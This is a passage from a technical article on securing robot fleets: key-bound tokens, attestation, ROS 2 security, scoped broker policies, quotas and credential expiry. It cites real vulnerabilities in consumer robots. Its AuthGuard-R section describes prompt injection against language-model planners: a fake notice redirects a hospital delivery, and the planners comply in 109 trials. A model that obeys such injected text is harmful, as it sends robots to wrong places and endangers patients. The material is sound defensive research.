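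The IETF has published two standards for this, both extending OAuth, a widely used framework for issuing tokens. *RFC 8705*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, uses the mutual TLS connection as the proof. The login server writes a hash of the client's certificate into the token. When the client uses the token, the receiving server hashes the certificate from the current connection and refuses the request if the two hashes differ. The robot signs once per connection, no matter how many commands follow. A thief cannot reuse a recording of an earlier connection because the server chooses a new random number each time.

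Large services often have a weak spot between the load balancer, a machine that spreads requests among several servers, and the servers behind it. The load balancer may handle the encrypted connection and then send the server a message identifying the client's certificate. *RFC 8705* leaves the security of that message to the operator. If the server accepts such messages from anyone who can reach it, a thief with a copied token can attach the robot's certificate, which isn't secret.

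The other standard, *RFC 9449*, defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP. It suits phone apps and web consoles, where client certificates are awkward because browsers open a window asking people to choose one. The client attaches a signed proof to every web request. The proof contains the request's method (such as "GET" or "POST"), its address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server can also require the proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the server recently issued.

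The server verifies the signature with the public key in the proof and checks that the token names the same key. It then compares the proof's method, address and token hash with the request. To limit replays, it accepts a proof for only seconds or minutes, and it can also store each proof's identifier and reject a second use. Fett and colleagues concede that storing identifiers is not always feasible when several servers share an address but have no shared storage. A copied proof may then work again until it is too old.

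DPoP does not sign the content of a request or the part of its address after a question mark. Suppose a console sends commands to an address that ends in "/command?robot=0001". An attacker who could alter the request on its way could change "dock" to "drive forward", or 0001 to 0002, and the proof would still be valid. The attacker would first have to get inside the encrypted connection, and changing the robot would work only if the token covered robot 0002. A maker can reduce this risk by adding the command and serial number to the signed proof, or by signing whole missions that name their robot.

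DPoP uses a web request's header, so it does not fit the MQTT connection between a robot and its broker. A maker would therefore probably choose mutual TLS for the robots and DPoP for the owners' apps.

Both methods depend on every server checking the key. Fett and colleagues expect a server unaware of DPoP to accept a DPoP-bound token as an ordinary bearer token. This lets a maker upgrade its servers one at a time, but until it finishes, a thief could use a stolen token on a server that still runs the old software.

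### Proving which software a robot runs

A key in a chip proves which robot is connecting, but an intruder may have replaced the robot's software. Attestation lets the control service check for this. As the robot starts, each program hashes the next one and sends the hash to the chip before running that program. The chip combines the hashes in registers that software can add to but cannot set to a chosen value. The control service then sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the register values. The service compares those values with the ones for approved software. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an answer the robot gave before the break-in.

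In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) fitted a TPM security chip to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. Before the robot could join the fleet's network, it had to pass a check of the chip's identity and the software hashes. The check delayed start-up by 314 milliseconds, which matters little for a robot that starts once a day, and it does not slow later commands. But the figure comes from a single robot. All four of the team's attack scenarios targeted the network, so they did not show how well the check keeps out a cloned robot.

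Attestation at start-up cannot detect an intruder who breaks into a program that is already running, at least until the robot restarts. It also cannot reveal a backdoor in an approved AI model. Each software update changes the expected hash, so if a maker forgets to add the new hash to the approved list, the control service will shut out healthy robots across the fleet.

### Identities in ROS 2

ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is a common framework for robot software. Systems that use it include warehouse robots from Clearpath and Fetch, NASA's VIPER rover and the Autoware self-driving software, according to *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026). ROS 2 programs normally exchange messages directly, through a layer called DDS. No broker checks identities, so each program has to check the others itself.

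ROS 2 assigns identities to enclaves. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security* defines an enclave as one or more processes with the same identity and access rules. Each enclave has its own certificate, private key and signed list of permissions. When two programs connect, each checks that an authority it trusts has signed the other's certificate.

A maker can create several enclaves on one robot, so that someone who breaks into the camera program does not gain the right to command the motors. But the maker can also copy the same enclave to every robot, which gives the fleet a shared secret again.

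According to the ROS 2 documentation, security is off by default, even when all the necessary files are present. After a developer turns it on, a program with faulty security files still starts, but without protection, unless the developer also selects the "Enforce" setting. The robot may appear to work normally, so an operator could easily miss the problem.

These defaults probably leave many robots unprotected. Even in their security study, Gonzales and colleagues sent driving commands to their robot unencrypted. They argue that DDS's security features need too much computing power and add too much data to each message for small computers that control a robot in real time.

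*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that, over a million samples, the average delay was about 4.19 times as long with DDS security and a virtual private network (a further layer of encryption) as with no security. The identities alone would presumably add less delay.

Whether a fourfold delay matters depends on the original delay. The TurtleBot3 received 50 driving commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. If an unprotected message takes 0.2 milliseconds to arrive, a protected one takes less than 1 millisecond, which hardly matters. If an unprotected message takes 5 milliseconds, a protected one takes about 21 and arrives after the next command has been sent.

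ROS 2's standard security covers authentication, encryption and permissions, but not attestation. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) cites a 2024 proposal, DDS Security+, that would use a TPM to add attestation.

### Four thefts

If a robot maker has introduced key-bound tokens and all its servers check them, a thief who finds a token in a log file cannot use it, because the log does not contain the private key. The two standards were designed to protect against this kind of theft.

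Binding a credential to a robot does not help if the thief has also copied the certificate and private key from the robot's flash storage. The copies work from any computer, and the server cannot tell that computer from the robot. Reading the storage can be easy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, found that anyone who connected by USB to the main board of Unitree's Go2 robot dog could copy all its storage without a password, including credentials and cryptographic material. A key in a secure chip would not have been copied this way, but ROS 2's standard tools store private keys as files.

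An intruder with full control of a running robot can use its key without copying it. The chip signs for any program that has permission to request a signature, and full control of the robot includes that permission. Fett and colleagues warn that apps have the same problem, because an attacker who can't extract the key can still produce valid proofs while the device is online.

The intruder may also prepare proofs with future dates. A dishonest technician with access to a robot for an afternoon could create enough proofs for a month. Each proof contains a hash of the token, so the proofs become useless when the token expires. Nonces are a stronger defence because the server chooses them and the technician cannot predict them.

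With these precautions and a key in a chip, the intruder's access through that key ends when the maker cleans the robot or the owner unplugs it. *Seeing is Not Believing* points out that ROS 2 protects a message only once it enters the secure channel, and does not show that the message matches the robot's physical state. Until then, the intruder could therefore report a false position with a genuine signature, and a dispatcher might send another robot into the compromised robot's path.

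A thief who has stolen an administrator's password can bypass binding completely by signing in from a laptop. The laptop generates its own key pair, and the login server issues a new token bound to that key, so every proof the laptop then sends is valid. Someone who has stolen the key that signs tokens can do much the same by writing the hash of their own key into a forged token.

To stop a thief who has an administrator's password, the maker also has to bind the sign-in, for example by accepting administrator sign-ins only from computers whose keys it has registered. The thief would then have to take over one of those computers, which is harder than stealing a password. A thief who managed it could still command the whole fleet with valid signatures.

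| What the thief has | Robot's key in a file | Robot's key in a secure chip |
|---|---|---|
| A copied token | Binding stops the thief | Binding stops the thief |
| The contents of the robot's storage | The thief can impersonate the robot from anywhere | The thief lacks the key |
| Control of the running robot | The thief can use the key and keep a copy | The thief can use the key only while in control |
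| An administrator's password | The thief gets a new token | The thief gets a new token, unless administrators also need a registered key |

Binding a key to one robot also does not limit how many robots that key can command, as the unrestricted certificates on Shark's vacuums showed. Yarbo had the same problem in addition to its shared passwords. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), a legitimate customer could use their own credential to monitor and send commands to every robot, so removing the shared login from the app would not have been enough.

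Separate keys leave a fleet as exposed to a single theft as one shared secret would, unless a rule limits each key to its own robot. Even without that rule, they make recovery easier, because the maker can cancel the stolen key without disturbing the other robots.

### Factories, repairs and resale

Issuing identities adds a step to production that also needs protection. Someone who misused the factory's enrolment station could obtain valid identities for robots that do not exist. A maker that outsources production has to trust another company with this station or send its own staff to run it.

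Without factory enrolment, the control service cannot easily tell who owns a new robot. Huang and colleagues found that the Go2 had no secret of its own to prove its identity when somebody registered it. If the robot had no recorded owner, Unitree's cloud accepted a claim from any account that supplied the robot's serial number and other setup details. The Bluetooth setup that revealed those details relied on a fixed key. A stranger could therefore claim a new robot before its buyer did, or one that its owner had reset before a sale.

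An attacker could also replay a request that releases a robot from its owner's account and then claim the robot. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate hardware-based key for each robot and a setup process in which both sides prove their identity. Unitree's cloud could then require the robot's signature before changing the robot's owner.

A robot with a secure chip keeps its identity when it is resold, but the seller must lose access. Under *RFC 8705*, a new certificate invalidates the tokens bound to the old one, so the maker can cut off the robot's existing tokens by issuing it a new certificate at the sale. The seller's phone has its own key and token, so the control service has to remove the seller's permission for that robot separately.

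Replacing a robot's main board also replaces its chip and key, so the repair shop needs a way to register the new key. An attacker with the same permission could register their own key under a stranger's serial number. The maker could require the owner to approve each replacement in the app, which would protect owners without limiting repairs to the maker's own workshops.

Older robots without secure chips can be updated so that each one generates its own key and stores it in a file. This protects against copied tokens but not against someone who reads the storage. Adding a chip, as Gonzales and colleagues did, is practical for a research robot but hardly for a million home vacuum cleaners.

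Switching to individual keys is risky if all the old robots share a password. An attacker who knows it can register a key in a robot's name before the robot does. The attacker can also use the old login until every robot has updated, but the maker can reduce that risk by refusing the old login for each serial number as soon as that robot has registered its own key.

### The authority that issues the certificates

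Giving each robot its own certificate makes the whole fleet depend on the certificate authority's private key. Anyone who holds that key can issue a valid certificate in any robot's name. In ROS 2, the same key usually signs permissions too. ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* warns that any user or process with access to the key file can add participants and change the system's policies.

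Robots don't need the certificate authority's private key to run, so the maker can keep it offline. The design notes for ROS 2 say to remove the folder that contains it before copying the security files to a robot. If the maker forgets this step and the robots share one authority, every robot will carry a key that can create identities for the whole fleet.

The maker can also create a separate authority for each robot. Someone who steals one authority's key can then forge identities for only one robot. But robots with different authorities do not automatically trust each other, which is inconvenient in a warehouse where they have to coordinate.

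A control service that trusts several certificate authorities depends on the security of each one's key. Campbell and colleagues warn that an attacker might obtain a certificate with the right name from a different authority that the server also trusts, and they recommend accepting only a few authorities. They also define a method that needs no authority, in which the server stores each client's certificate in advance and accepts only those certificates.

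With a list of keys, the shared authority is the database, because anyone who can edit it can add their own key. However, the maker can find a false entry by comparing the list with its production and repair records, whereas certificates forged with a stolen key, like forged tokens, leave no record on the maker's servers.

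## Limiting what a credential may do

A credential's scope is the set of robots, actions, places and limits it covers. A private key that never leaves its robot's chip can still command the whole fleet if the servers allow it. Binding a key to the chip does not stop an intruder who controls the running robot from using it, but a narrow scope restricts the intruder to what the servers let that robot do.

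### The same request under two policies

Suppose a thief has copied robot 0001's certificate and private key and wants to change the settings of robot 0002. The broker checks a policy, which lists what each client may do. The two policies below restate examples from AWS's documentation in plain words, with simpler topic names.

| Request | Own-name policy | Wildcard policy |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | Only under the name registered for the certificate | Only under the name registered for the certificate |
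| Publish | Only on topics that begin with "robots/[own name]/" | On any topic that begins with "robots/" |
| Subscribe | Only to topics that begin with "robots/[own name]/" | To any topic that begins with "robots/" |

The thief's request takes three steps:

1. The thief connects as robot 0001. The certificate is genuine and belongs to that name, so the broker accepts the connection under both policies.
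2. The thief publishes a message on "robots/0002/settings".
3. Under the own-name policy, the broker replaces the placeholder with the connected robot's name, a step AWS describes for its own service. The rule now reads "robots/0001/", the thief's topic doesn't match it, and the broker refuses the message. Under the wildcard policy the topic matches, and the broker delivers the message to robot 0002.

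The thief could also ask to read "robots/+/state", which covers every robot's reports. The own-name policy blocks this too, because the request does not begin with "robots/0001/", but the wildcard policy allows it. Gaps like this exposed DJI's Romo vacuums and an unknown number of Shark vacuums.

AWS's *Amazon IoT policies overly permissive* describes an automated check that looks for overly broad wildcards in device policies and rates them critical. A device's policy should normally cover that device and at most a few others. If it is broader, an attacker with one compromised certificate could read or change the settings and jobs (tasks such as installing an update) of every device in the account.

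The placeholder has to stand for a name the client cannot choose. MQTT clients supply their own identifier when they connect, and a developer might build the policy on that identifier. In an example from AWS, a client connects with a plus sign as its identifier. The broker puts the plus sign into the rule where the device's name should be, and the client can then subscribe to the topics of every device. A maker can prevent this by accepting only the name registered for each certificate, as both policies above do. AWS's *Certificate policy examples* show another method, which builds the topic from the certificate's identifier.

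### Reading, driving, configuring and updating

A credential limited to one robot may still allow more than its holder needs. A maker could divide the rights roughly like this:

| Holder | Read | Drive | Configure | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's phone | Own robots | Own robots | Ordinary settings of own robots | May approve an update |
| Dispatcher | Position and state at one site | Robots at that site | No | No |
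| Support worker | One robot, with the owner's consent | No | That robot, with the owner's consent | No |
| Update server | Software versions | No | No | Approved files only |

A thief with the dispatcher's credential could then send robots to the wrong places but could not watch their cameras or replace their software.

A broker can enforce part of this division by limiting which topics a credential may use. VDA 5050 puts orders and state reports on separate topics, so a program that only draws a map of the robots doesn't need permission to publish orders. But these rules apply to whole topics, whatever the messages contain. Commands to cross a hall and to lift a load are both sent on the order topic, so a maker who wants to allow one and forbid the other must add a check in the control service or the robot.

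When an app's users sign in through AWS's identity service, AWS checks two policies and allows an action only if both permit it. A robot maker could use one policy to limit what any customer can do and the other to set each customer's own permissions. A careless wildcard in one policy would then do no harm as long as the other was narrow.

The four categories also overlap. Reading a robot's reports can do serious harm if they contain camera images or a Wi-Fi password. On the Shark vacuums, permission to configure gave full control because the software ran the text of one setting as a command. Permission to update includes the other three, since whoever can install new software can make the robot do anything its hardware permits.

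A program sometimes has to pass part of its authority to another. A dispatcher might use a separate planner for one robot's route and withhold rights over the other 999, which the planner doesn't need. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls this narrowing "scope attenuation". It is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that writes standards for online identity.

Some token formats let the holder narrow a token without contacting the login server. The macaroon, one format that South names, carries a list of restrictions and a code calculated from them. To add "robot 0001 only", the dispatcher uses the current code as the key to calculate a new code from the added restriction, then gives the planner the new code but not the old one. The planner can add restrictions in the same way but cannot remove any, because it lacks the earlier code. The server has the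 original key, so it can repeat the calculation and enforce the whole list.

### A signed mission for each job

A hospital robot might have to take a medicine package from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that everything should be delivered to Station 103. The language model that plans the route treats the notice as an instruction and sends the robot to 103. A physical safety check would not detect the error, because the robot hits nobody and breaks no speed limit.

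In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) call this "safety-compliant mission hijacking" and propose a defence that assumes an attacker may fully control the language model. The model can suggest how to do a job, but a fixed program outside the model, the authorisation gate, decides whether each action belongs to the job.

The operator first describes the job in ordinary language. Software turns the description into a structured mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, limits such as maximum speed, and an expiry time. If something is ambiguous, such as "the office" in a building with several offices, the software prompts the operator to clarify. The operator then checks the mission and signs it.

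The gate then makes these checks before each action:

1. The operator's certificate and signature are valid.
2. The mission is complete and unexpired, and nobody has cancelled or already finished it.
3. The mission names this robot.
4. The action, object, place and numerical values fall within the mission, and any required conditions hold.
5. Enough people have approved the action, if it is a risky one.

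A separate safety check must also accept the action before the robot carries it out. The gate tracks where each value came from. Text from a camera may inform the route, but it can't replace a destination that the operator signed. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator has to sign a new mission.

The third check stops a mission meant for one robot from running on another. The signature covers the robot's name, so a thief cannot change it. The gate compares that name with an identity it already trusts, such as one held in a secure chip, and ignores any other name that arrives over the network. This matters most in mixed fleets, where a small service robot and an industrial arm may both accept the command "move object" but differ greatly in strength.

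### What the AuthGuard-R trials covered

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two small language models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. They tried six types of attack, including a changed destination, a swapped object and an exceeded limit. The false instructions reached the planner as text labelled as coming from a camera, a microphone or a printed note. In half the trials the wording came from fixed templates, and in the other half a second copy of the model, given the planner's last answer, rewrote it. They ran each combination of model, attack and wording method ten times, for a total of 240 trials.

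The planners followed the false instruction in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions from both models. Haiku complied in 11 of 60 trials with fixed wording and 12 of 60 with rewritten wording, while Qwen complied in 50 and 36. An operator who relied on the planner to resist false instructions would therefore get much less protection with Qwen than with Haiku.

The 109 rejections came from many repeats of a few attacks, so they are weaker evidence than rejections of 109 different attacks would be. None of the 40 attempts to make a planner use an unapproved tool or sensor succeeded, so the live trials never tested the gate against that violation.

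The gate also blocked all eleven forbidden actions that the researchers wrote by hand. One was an attempt to use a mission on the wrong robot, which the 240 trials did not include. The only evidence for the cross-robot rule is therefore that single test and a mathematical proof. According to the proof, no action outside a signed mission can pass unless someone breaks the cryptography, but this assumes that the gate applies its rules correctly and that the robot's record of its own identity is correct.

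The gate allowed all seven legitimate actions in the hand-written set. Seven is too few to show that it rarely blocks legitimate actions, since a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of them would still allow all seven about 13% of the time.

The researchers did not connect the gate to a real robot, a simulator or a ROS 2 control loop, so the trials don't show how the gate would handle sensor errors, plans that change halfway or a robot that is already moving. If the robot's positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the gate may approve an action in the wrong room.

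The analysis also assumes that the operator's signing key is safe. In a fleet, a scheduling program might sign the missions for all 1,000 robots, and a thief with its key could sign a valid mission for each one. The operator can reduce this risk by having each robot accept only the signing key for its own site. The gate should also run on the robot, because an attacker who took over a central gate would remove the check for every robot.

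### Quotas and second approvals

A quota limits how many commands a credential can send, or how many robots it can reach, in a given time. The smaller the quota is relative to the fleet, the more it helps. If a dispatcher gives each of 1,000 robots a new order every 20 minutes, it sends 50 orders a minute. The operator might set the limit at 100 to allow for busy periods. A thief with the dispatcher's credential could still reach every robot in ten minutes, while a program with no quota might need only a second or so. The delay helps only if an alarm or a person reacts within those ten minutes.

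Quotas work much better for rare actions. If support staff take remote control of about ten robots a day, a limit of 20 a day barely affects them, but a thief would need 50 days to take control of every robot in the fleet.

South suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of operations, because an automated client can do a lot before even a short-lived credential expires. The servers have to share one count. If five servers each allow 20 operations and count separately, the real limit is 100. The limit should also apply to the account, since a thief who can sign in may otherwise get a new token with a fresh allowance whenever the old one runs out. A thief can also use up the allowance to lock out the real operator, who then needs another way to send urgent commands.

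The operator can require a second person to approve actions that affect many robots. In AuthGuard-R, ordinary driving in a public corridor needs one approval, entering a restricted area may need two, and disabling a safety interlock may need approval from a set number of people in a larger group. Each approval covers one action in one version of one mission, so a supervisor who approves a robot's entry to one locked room has not approved its entry to any other.

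A thief could avoid a rule about "fleet-wide actions" by splitting one command to 1,000 robots into 1,000 separate commands. The rule therefore has to count how many robots an account affects over time. It could require a second approval once an account has reconfigured more than 20 robots in an hour. A thief who stayed within that limit would need 50 hours to reconfigure the whole fleet.

The second person also needs an independent view of the command. An intruder who controls the console both people use can show them a routine change to ten robots while getting them to sign a different command. A separate device that displays the actual command and the number of robots it affects prevents this, provided the approver reads it.

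### Dividing the fleet into cells

Some makers will keep a shared secret for a while, perhaps because older robots cannot hold individual keys. They can still reduce the damage by dividing the fleet into cells and giving each cell a different secret.

In the fleet of N = 1,000 robots, each robot has a chance p = 0.001 per year that someone extracts its secret. When all the robots shared one secret, the expected loss was about 632 robots. If the fleet is instead divided into 20 cells of 50, each with its own secret, a thief can compromise a cell by extracting the secret from any of its robots. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9% per year for each cell. The expected loss falls to 1,000 × 0.049, or about 49 robots, and a single theft can compromise at most 50.

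For cells of m robots, the expected loss is N × (1 − (1 − p)^m):

| Robots in a cell | Number of cells | Expected loss in a year | Most that one theft can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 250 | 4 | 221 | 250 |
| 50 | 20 | 49 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Cells do not make theft less likely, because thieves still have the same 1,000 robots to try. The chance of at least one theft in a year remains 63%, and the operator would lose two or more cells in about a quarter of years.

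These figures assume independent thefts, but a thief may buy several robots. If the maker assigns home robots to cells at random, a thief who buys ten would get the secrets of about eight cells on average, and with them access to about 400 robots. If each robot had its own secret, the thief would have access only to the ten purchased. Cells are therefore a useful temporary measure for an old fleet, but they don't justify putting shared secrets in a new one.

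Dividing the fleet into cells is more useful for central credentials, which somebody has to hold anyway. If each cell has its own administrator account with a one-in-a-thousand chance of theft a year, the expected loss is 1 robot a year, the same as with one account for the whole fleet. The chance of some loss rises from 0.1% to about 2%, but each theft reaches 50 robots instead of 1,000. A master account over all 20 cells would again let one theft reach all 1,000 robots.

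The operator also has to choose which robots to group in each cell. One cell per building is easy to run, and a site can disconnect itself without affecting the others. AWS gives an example policy that suits this arrangement, letting a device read only the command topic for its registered location, such as "command/Seattle". But a thief who takes over a cell can then stop every robot in that building. If each cell instead has a few robots at every site, the thief can stop only two or three in each of 20 buildings, and the sites can probably replace those from their spares. But all 20 sites then have an intruder to deal with.

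### Limits that remote commands cannot change

All these limits depend on servers or software that an attacker might take over. A robot can also have physical limits that apply no matter who sends the command.

The most useful limit is on speed, because a robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed (E = ½mv²). A 90-kilogram machine, about the weight of Yarbo's robots, has 11 joules of kinetic energy at half a metre per second and 180 joules at two metres per second. Its stopping distance also grows quickly. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the robot by one metre per second every second, it stops within about 23 centimetres at the lower speed and 2.4 metres at the higher speed.

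How well a limit protects the robot depends on where it is stored. If the maximum speed is an ordinary setting on the control service, a thief whose stolen credential allows changes to the robot's settings can raise it before driving. It is much safer to store the maximum in a separate controller between the main computer and the motors, which measures wheel speed and cuts the power if the wheels go too fast. The main computer can lower the limit, but only somebody at the robot can raise it, for example with a key switch. The same design can limit the force of a robot arm.

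An emergency stop should likewise cut motor power through a circuit that software can't close again, so that a person has to reset it at the robot. Andreas Makris claims that an intruder could release the stop on Yarbo's robots remotely. If he is right, software controlled the stop on those robots.

The controller's own software also needs protection. If it receives updates through the same channel as the rest of the robot, a thief who controls that channel can remove the limit. A maker could require someone to press a button on the robot before the controller accepts an update. But fixing a fault in this safety software would then require visiting every robot or having every owner press the button.

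A speed limit does not prevent every kind of misuse, because a slow robot can still deliver medicine to the wrong ward, film a private room or park in front of a fire exit. A robot's fallback action also has to suit the machine and its surroundings, since stopping is not always safe. The robotaxis in Wuhan halted in traffic, and a drone cannot just switch off its motors in the air.

### Authorisation as part of physical safety

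South argues that permissions become a safety matter when software acts in the physical world without a person directing each step. Engineers usually leave permissions to the IT department and speed limits to safety staff. For a fleet of delivery drones or a city's water network, he writes, authorisation "becomes a fundamental component of the system's safety case", the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

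He reasons that a mistaken permission can cause irreversible harm there, so the permission should state a safe operating range in a form that machines can enforce. For the water network, this could mean keeping reservoirs between two levels and capping the pressure. If a consequential decision falls outside the range, the system has to pass it to a human operator. It also has to record which agent did what, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

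South supports this with scenarios but no tests or accident data. The incidents with household robots make his point plausible, since a missing ownership check was enough to let a stranger control a robot in someone else's home. If he is right, a maker should review and test a change to the broker's policy as carefully as a change to the robot's brakes.

It is still risky to set a physical limit only in a permission, because anyone who can edit the policy can raise the limit. Chepuri and Srivastava keep the permission and physical-limit checks separate for a related reason, which also applies to software updates: a valid signature does not make an action safe. A system can use both kinds of limit if the robot enforces an absolute maximum and each mission's permission sets a lower one. For example, a robot that can never exceed two metres per second might get permission for only half a metre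 per second in a hospital corridor.

### Policy errors

A more detailed policy leaves more room for mistakes, and a gate can enforce only the restrictions the policy contains. In an early AuthGuard-R run, the gate let a robot return to base because the researchers had left out the condition that its battery be low. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

Mistakes in cloud policies can be less obvious. AWS reports that some customers confuse MQTT wildcards with the wildcards in its own policies. A robot maker might forbid subscriptions to "robots/+/camera", expecting the rule to cover every robot. But the policy treats the plus sign as an ordinary character, so the rule does not block a request to subscribe to "robots/0002/camera". If another rule broadly allows subscriptions, the request succeeds. AWS has an automated check for this mistake too. Listing what each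 robot may do is safer than allowing everything and listing the exceptions.

A maker can also test for such errors. Before releasing any policy change, it has one test robot try to read data from another and send it commands. The change goes live only if the broker rejects both attempts. This test takes little effort and would probably have revealed the gap in DJI's broker.

A policy that is too strict locks out legitimate robots. In AWS's service, a corrected policy takes effect for every device that uses it as soon as the maker sets it as the default version. AWS tells customers to check that all of those devices can still connect and to restore the old version if any cannot. Trying the new policy on ten robots first would be safer, for the same reason that makers stage software updates.

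### Operator workload

If each of 1,000 robots does 20 jobs a day and a person takes ten seconds to check and sign each job, checking takes about 56 hours of work a day. Few operators would pay for that, and those who did might gain little protection. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a submission to the American standards agency, argues that requiring approval for every action fails at this scale because people start to click "allow" without reading.

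The foundation recommends that people set rules in advance about which actions and resources an AI agent may use and when it must stop and ask. The authorisation system should enforce these rules rather than relying on the agent to follow them. The foundation's submission concerns AI agents in general, but the method suits robots. At the start of a shift, a supervisor could sign a permission for 50 named robots to carry goods between certain zones below a certain speed. The scheduling program could then sign individual missions within that permission. A thief who stole the scheduler's key would be limited to the same robots, zones and speed.

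This saves work but makes permissions somewhat less precise. A permission broad enough for a whole shift covers many journeys that nobody has asked for, and anyone who steals the credential can order any of them.

### Emergencies

During a fire or a dangerous software fault, somebody may need to command every robot immediately, with no time to sign missions or find a second approver. The server that checks permissions may also be unreachable. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, the gate rejects ordinary actions if it cannot complete its checks, which is sensible for a delivery but could leave a robot blocking an exit.

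One proposal is to let the robot take a small set of emergency actions without a new mission: stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe place and calling for help. Each action has its own narrow conditions, and a spoken or written claim of an emergency does not by itself change the mission. An operator has to test these actions with many robots at once, because a hundred robots returning to the same safe place could block a corridor that people need.

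A list written in advance will not cover every emergency, so most operators will probably want one account that can do more. They can keep its key offline and have every use set off an alarm. They can also make robots easier to stop than to restart, for example by letting one person stop all the robots in a building but requiring two people and an inspection to restart them. A thief with the emergency key could still halt the fleet, which is serious for robotaxis in traffic but much less so for vacuum cleaners.

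## Limiting how long stolen authority lasts

Even a credential with narrow permissions is dangerous if it works forever, because a thief can copy it today and use it next year. Makers therefore give credentials an expiry time and keep a way to cancel them earlier.

### Expiry, renewal and revocation

Many login systems issue two credentials. The client sends an access token with each request, and this token might last an hour. A refresh token lasts for weeks or months, and the client sends it only to the login server, to renew the access token. A robot can use its private key and certificate for renewal instead. The cycle has four steps:

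1. The client signs in, and the login server issues an access token and a refresh token.
2. The client sends the access token with each request. The receiving server checks the signature and compares the expiry time with its own clock.
3. Before the access token expires, the client sends the refresh token to the login server, which checks that nobody has cancelled it and issues a new access token.
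4. If the maker learns of a theft, it cancels the refresh token, so the next renewal fails. The current access token still works until it expires, unless the receiving servers also check a list of cancelled tokens.

A thief who steals an access token at a random moment in its lifetime L has L/2 left to use it, on average. Robots often renew their tokens early in case the connection fails. If a robot renews halfway through each token's lifetime, a thief who copies its current token has between L/2 and L left, or 3L/4 on average.

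A thief who also has the refresh token keeps access until somebody cancels that token. If access tokens last 15 minutes and the maker notices the theft and cancels the refresh token after 30 days, the thief has access for 30 days instead of at most 15 minutes.

Some login servers therefore accept each refresh token only once and issue a new one with every renewal. If the same token arrives twice, somebody has copied it. The server can't distinguish the thief from the real client, so it cancels both sessions and the owner has to sign in again. This check misses the theft if the real client never renews its token, for example because the owner has stopped using the app.

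### The proposal of 5 to 60 minutes

In *AI Security*, an article for the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, Kolhe (2026) proposes that credentials for physical systems last 5 to 60 minutes. His sample token specifies a person, the AI agent acting for that person, the service the agent may contact and a single permission. The token expires when the maintenance window closes. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells login systems, and he offers no test or data to support the 5-to-60-minute range.

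A lifetime in this range would stop a thief from using a token found in last month's log, but it may not limit how many robots a thief can reach. Sammy Azdoufal counted 6,700 DJI devices in nine minutes, which is about 740 a minute, or 3,700 in five minutes. To keep the number below 100, the token would have had to expire after eight seconds.

This was the rate at which devices reported to him, not a measured rate of commands, and even the reporting rate is uncertain. The Verge says the vacuums sent data every three seconds. At that rate, all 6,700 would have sent about 1.2 million messages in nine minutes, but he collected just over 100,000. Some vacuums may have reported less often, or his program may have processed messages slowly, in which case a better program would have needed less time. A thief would have to send commands to each vacuum separately. Reaching 6,700 in five minutes takes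 about 22 commands a second, which an ordinary laptop can manage if the broker sets no quota.

A short token lifetime would not have stopped Azdoufal, because he was using his own vacuum's token and could have kept renewing it like any other customer.

A thief can also use a few minutes of access to gain longer-lasting access, for example by creating a second account or altering software. Manufacturers can make this harder by requiring people to sign in again before they add a credential or install an update.

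### Robots that lose their connection

Expiry is a problem when a robot checks permissions itself and loses its connection. For example, if a signed mission is valid for L minutes and the robot is offline for longer, it cannot get a new permission and must stop, continue with reduced rights or accept the expired one.

How often this happens depends on L. Suppose each of 1,000 warehouse robots loses its connection once a day and renews each permission halfway through the permission's lifetime, L. Outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m = 10 minutes, so most are short and a few are long. The chance that an outage outlasts the permission is then (2m/L) × (e^(−L/2m) − e^(−L/m)).

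| Lifetime of the permission | Average time left for a thief | Robots that run out in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Under 4 minutes | 689 |
| 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 332 |
| 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 16 |
| 8 hours | 6 hours | Practically none |

The shortest credential lifetime in Kolhe's range leaves more than 40 times as many robots without a valid credential as the longest. An operator with patchy Wi-Fi would probably choose a lifetime of an hour or more.

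If a robot stops when its permission expires, a thief can't use the expired permission. This suits a vacuum cleaner, but anyone who can jam the radio for L minutes can halt the robots, and some will stop in bad places. Caixin reported that some passengers were stranded on an expressway when Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan.

If robots accept expired permissions while offline, they can keep working, but a thief with an old permission can jam a robot's connection and then use that permission. Expiry would protect only online robots, for which the maker could have cancelled the permission anyway. A fixed grace period limits the risk, but it is equivalent to giving the permission a longer lifetime.

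With reduced rights, a robot might finish crossing a junction, leave a lift and drive slowly to a parking place, but reject new destinations, settings and updates. A thief who jams the connection therefore gains very little. The maker has to design and test this extra mode, including what happens when the parking place is full, but it is still the best of the three options for most robots that move among people.

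### When expiry halts the fleet

Short lifetimes also make every robot depend on the renewal service. If 1,000 robots renew five-minute permissions halfway through their lifetime and the service fails, the first permissions expire after two and a half minutes and the last after five. With 24-hour permissions renewed the same way, engineers have twelve hours before the first robot is affected. When the service returns, all the robots may request renewal at once and overload it, so each should wait a random time before trying.

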